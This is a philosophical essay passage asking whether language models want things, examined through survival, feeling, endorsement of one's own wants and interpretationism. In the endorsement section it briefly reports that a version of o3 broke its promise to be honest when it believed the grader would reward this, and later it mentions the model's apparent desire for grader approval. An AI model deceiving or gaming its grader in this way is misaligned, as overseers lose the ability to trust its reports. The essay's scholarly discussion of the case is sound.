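A chatbot doesn't break down when it produces the wrong words. Quanta Magazine concludes that what a model says "has no bearing on what it is". That is true of a finished model, but during reinforcement learning a model's answers affect how its weights change. A separate program makes those changes, though, and the model would remain intact on a disk if nobody ran it again. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that ChatGPT can take on a goal stated in ordinary language and partly check its results against that goal, but denies that ChatGPT has any norms of its own making.

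Some human wants are a problem for premise 2. A hunger striker wants a change in the law more than food. Ruth's wish for morning light has little to do with survival, since she would survive just as well in the gloomy basement. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that a system that really cared would put existing before completing other people's goals. But people often put a goal before their own existence, even when the goal is to help someone else.

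He could answer that premise 2 is about where caring comes from, not what each want is for. Perhaps having a body with needs made Ruth a creature to whom things matter, and her other concerns grew out of that. He would then have to explain how a concern can become independent of the body's needs and still be hers. Habits might be one way this happens. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits are autonomous identities that go beyond the organism. A smoker's habit grows stronger each time he smokes, so in a sense it keeps itself going even as it damages his body. But if a habit can have something at stake in its own right, a machine with no body to keep alive might have such habits too.

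An exceptionalist might instead say that Ruth's wish for light counts because it developed indirectly from bodily needs. But a language model's goals also developed from bodily needs, those of the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. The natural reply is that those needs belong to other people. That is a reasonable distinction, close to Shea's, but the argument then depends on whose goals they are rather than on survival.

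Di Paolo also imagines a robot that would pass his test. Its skills fade unless it uses them, but using them can make it overheat. It would have to balance practice against temperature and energy, and it might ask to put off a job until tomorrow. He thinks such a robot would not be indifferent to anything it did. His argument therefore separates present AI from living and lifelike systems, but not machines in general from people.

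Engineers have begun to work on machines of this sort. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) turns embodiment, participation in language and precariousness into engineering requirements that an artificial system must meet at the same time. According to the paper, language agents without bodies meet only the language requirement, but some existing systems meet all three.

Whether those systems have anything at stake depends on what kind of precariousness is required. A programmer could make a chatbot delete itself when a number labelled "energy" reaches zero, but few people would think it then had something to lose. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility (roughly, that of the whole, of the processes that make it up, and of its energy supply). They illustrate these with a glider, a pattern of five lit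 squares in a simulation called the Game of Life. Every four steps the glider re-forms one square further along the diagonal, and an obstacle can destroy it. It is fragile and in some sense keeps itself going, but it is hard to believe that it wants to. Unlike a cell, it doesn't adjust its behaviour to its own state.

If premise 2 is right, people differ in kind from today's language models, but human wanting is no more special than a bacterium's. The difference could become one of degree as engineers build machines that maintain more of themselves.

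### Feeling

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that chatbots have beliefs and desires. They set out the argument from feeling in order to answer it:

1. To desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be.
2. Language models cannot feel pleasure or displeasure.
3. So language models have no desires.

Cappelen and Dever's first reply is that some human desires bring no pleasure. Dever wants to run another 50-kilometre race, but gets no pleasure when it seems to him that he has. The example is less damaging than it looks, because he might still be upset if he had to drop out after 40 kilometres, and an exceptionalist could weaken premise 1 to require only one of the two feelings.

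They also suggest that pleasure may matter to desire only because it moves people to act, in which case anything that played the same role in a machine would be enough. Finally, they argue that if desire does require felt pleasure, we should conclude that language models feel pleasure, since we already have reason to think the models have desires. The reasoning is valid, but it will persuade only people who are more confident that language models have desires than that they lack feelings. Anyone else could reasonably conclude from the same premise that language models have no desires.

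Unfelt human wants are a more serious problem for premise 1. Fischman's cocaine users pressed one button more than the other without feeling any difference. The Transmitter's *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists, describes other things people do without awareness. Someone jostled at a party steadies a drink without noticing. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the part of the brain that first processes vision, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet they can guess better than chance where an object is, and some respond to fear or anger in faces they don't consciously see.

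The neuroscientists take these cases as a warning that a chatbot can sound caring without feeling anything. That is a fair conclusion, but the same cases also count against premise 1. If people can pursue a goal without any experience of doing so, then the lack of experience in a machine does not show that it has no goal. (Steadying a drink may be too slight to count as wanting, but pressing a button for cocaine is a better candidate.)

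An exceptionalist can reply that all these people are able to feel, even if they felt nothing relevant at the time. On this view, an agent can want things only if it is able to feel, but it need not feel each want. This fits the cases but does not explain why a want should depend on a capacity that plays no part in it.

If a drug blocked all Ruth's pleasure and displeasure for a week and she kept ringing the agent and raising her offer, most people would probably say that she still wanted the flat. The exceptionalist might answer that her earlier feelings formed the want, and that it would fade if the drug never wore off. That may be true of people, but it would show only that feeling keeps human wants going, as food does, not that feeling is part of what wanting is. Something else might keep a machine's wants going.

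The argument from feeling also relies on introspection in two places. People know partly by introspection that they have feelings. This use is modest, since even Schwitzgebel allows that people may judge a severe pain accurately. The more doubtful use is in premise 1, which makes feeling essential to desire and not just a common accompaniment. Much of the premise's appeal is that feeling seems essential when people think about their own strong wants. That brings back step 2, because it relies on introspection to show what wanting consists of. An exceptionalist could appeal instead to how people use the word "want", but people also say that a man who is fast asleep wants a new job.

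Premise 2 may well be true, but it is hard to test and nobody has shown it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that when an animal behaves as though it is in pain, we don't suppose that it learned to do so by imitating creatures in pain. A language model did learn by imitation, so its talk of pain or pleasure is weak evidence that it feels anything. But the weakness of this evidence doesn't show that it feels nothing. The neuroscientists themselves say there is no consensus about how consciousness arises.

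If both premises are true, the difference is one of kind, because having no feelings is different from having weak ones. People would still share this advantage with every animal that can feel.

### Endorsing one's own wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in having wants about their wants. He described an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it, and who sides against his craving. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

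In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) makes a related distinction. He thinks people share "basic" desires with other animals but also have "super" desires, which depend on language and involve a commitment. Ruth might feel drawn to the canal flat for weeks before telling herself that she is going for it. She then treats the matter as settled when she plans her budget or turns down other viewings.

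One can build an argument for step 5 on this capacity:

1. To want something in the human sense, an agent must be able to endorse or reject its wants for reasons.
2. People can do this.
3. Present AI systems cannot.
4. So present AI systems do not want in the human sense.

Premise 1 is too strong if "the human sense" covers everything people want. A baby wants milk without having any view about whether to want it. The argument therefore concerns only a sophisticated kind of wanting that adults sometimes have.

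The experiment with reversed moral opinions casts some doubt on premise 2, since most people accepted at least one reversed opinion as their own. If people will defend whatever opinion an experimenter presents as theirs, their endorsement is weak evidence of what they value. A defender of the premise can answer that a capacity may be real even if people often use it badly, just as many people who can add have missed an error in a restaurant bill. People caught more of the reversals when they had felt strongly about the statement, which suggests that they were checking the opinions against something, though not very well.

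Frankish's idea of commitment suggests another reply. Someone who endorses an opinion may be committing to it as well as reporting what they already think, and a commitment based on false information is still a commitment. This fits Strandberg's finding that people's altered political answers persisted. But exceptionalists usually value endorsement because it is supposed to make a want the agent's own, and that is less convincing if an experimenter can decide what a person endorses by doctoring a questionnaire.

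Better evidence for premise 2 comes from what people do about wants they reject. A smoker who is trying to stop may give his cigarettes to a friend and ask her not to return them however much he begs. An observer can see him do this, and see how hard it is for him, without relying on his account of his motives.

Premise 3 is uncertain. A language model can criticise its own draft and write a better one, and it will readily say which of its tendencies it disapproves of. But Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite an argument by Millière that present training methods give models only shallow tendencies, which vary with the prompt and fall short of real deliberation about norms. For example, the version of o3 that promised to be honest had only a weak commitment to honesty, since it usually broke the promise when it believed the grader would reward this. Researchers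 could test for firmer commitments by letting a model restrict its own later choices in a way that lowers its score, and checking whether it does so consistently when they change the wording.

The difference here is probably one of degree. Children gradually learn to resist and revise their wants, and adults vary in how well they do it. A language model could have a little of this ability, but much less than most people have.

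### Desire as a good explanation

All these arguments assume that wanting needs some special ingredient, which interpretationists deny. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. On this view, the system doesn't have to be conscious or have any particular internal structure.

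If we explain that a woman buys coffee because she wants some, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups but may want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict when she will next want coffee. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is also an easy explanation to use, but it is much less useful. We can predict almost nothing from it, because we have no independent way to tell when an apple has this desire.

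Interpretationists don't have to accept every attribution that people find natural. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that ELIZA, an early chatbot, convinces someone in an hour's conversation that it has desires. That person would be wrong, because treating ELIZA as a table of stock replies predicts its behaviour, including its blunders, better than treating it as having desires.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, which they don't claim, there is evidence that language models have desires. They give a separate reason for taking this idea seriously. A model can make up a name for Robespierre, such as "Marion Starlight", and use it to refer to him. On the standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. Anyone who denies that models have intentions must therefore find another theory of names or say that the new name refers to nobody.

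An interpretationist can judge each supposed desire separately. A desire for its grader's approval helps to explain what the later version of o3 did, but a desire for pandas to be saved explains nothing about how Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote.

One objection is that how easy an explanation is to use depends on who is using it. A being that could easily track every atom in Ruth's body would not need to credit her with desires, but she would surely still have them. Frankish, who follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, answers this well by saying that there may be a real pattern in her behaviour, which talk of desires describes whether or not a particular observer needs it.

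Frankish nevertheless grants language models very few desires. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, then asked where the bride was that day and which town a devoted reader should visit. He could predict its answers only by supposing that it believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv, so he grants it that belief and millions of others. But Dennett's method credits a system with the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks that a language model has no needs. He allows it just one basic desire, to play a "chat game" whose aim is to give cooperative replies, and it wants to produce particular replies only as a means to this. He calls such models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but hardly any desires.

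Frankish credits people with more desires than chatbots because people's talk is connected to much of their other behaviour. This clearly distinguished people from chatbots that could only produce text, but AI agents now edit files, run programs and use websites. We can predict what a coding agent will do after a test fails by supposing that it wants the test to pass. Frankish could call this another means of playing the chat game, but that would explain about as little as calling everything Ruth does a means of living her life.

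### How language models do on the usual tests

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a range of philosophical theories of belief and desire, starting with those that require the least of an agent's internal workings. It finds that almost all of them suggest that agents built from language models can have both. On the simplest theory, a desire is a disposition to act. Some theories also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which a system that couldn't feel anything would lack.

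Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They are confident about representation. One of their main examples is a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using separate programs, the researchers could tell from the network's activations alone whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. They had also left one of the four possible opening moves out of the network's training, and it played just as successfully after that move. The network seems to have built an internal model of the board because that helped it predict moves, which is further evidence against the word "only" in step 4.

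However, a network can represent a board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether language models have the dispositions that desire requires. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, follow a plan and revise it when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, and each session starts without memory of earlier ones.

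These two points seem less damaging than Goldstein and Levinstein suggest. Ruth can want to finish a report even though her employer decides which ones she writes, and someone with severe amnesia can still want lunch.

Instability is a bigger problem, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it may be the most serious. Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. If Ruth pursued the canal home when her friend called it a flat but lost interest when he called it an apartment, he would doubt that she wanted it. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may lie behind the varied behaviour. Researchers could test the second suggestion, because it implies that a model's behaviour should change when the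 user seems to want something different, but not when the user only rephrases the request.

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a proposal close to the first suggestion. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, and that this entity has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *From cacophony to hierarchy* explains that he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs. If attributing these states explained the entity's behaviour well, an interpretationist would see little left to settle, but someone who thinks desire requires feeling would still ask whether the entity feels anything.

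For interpretationists, human and AI wanting differ in degree. Frankish accepts that it can be useful to treat even a thermostat as having a goal, though a very crude one, since the thermostat can't tell a room from anything else. A coding agent's goals explain much more, such as why it rewrites a file after a failed test. Ruth's wish to live by the canal might explain why she saved for six years, turned down a job in another city and still slows down whenever she walks past the building.
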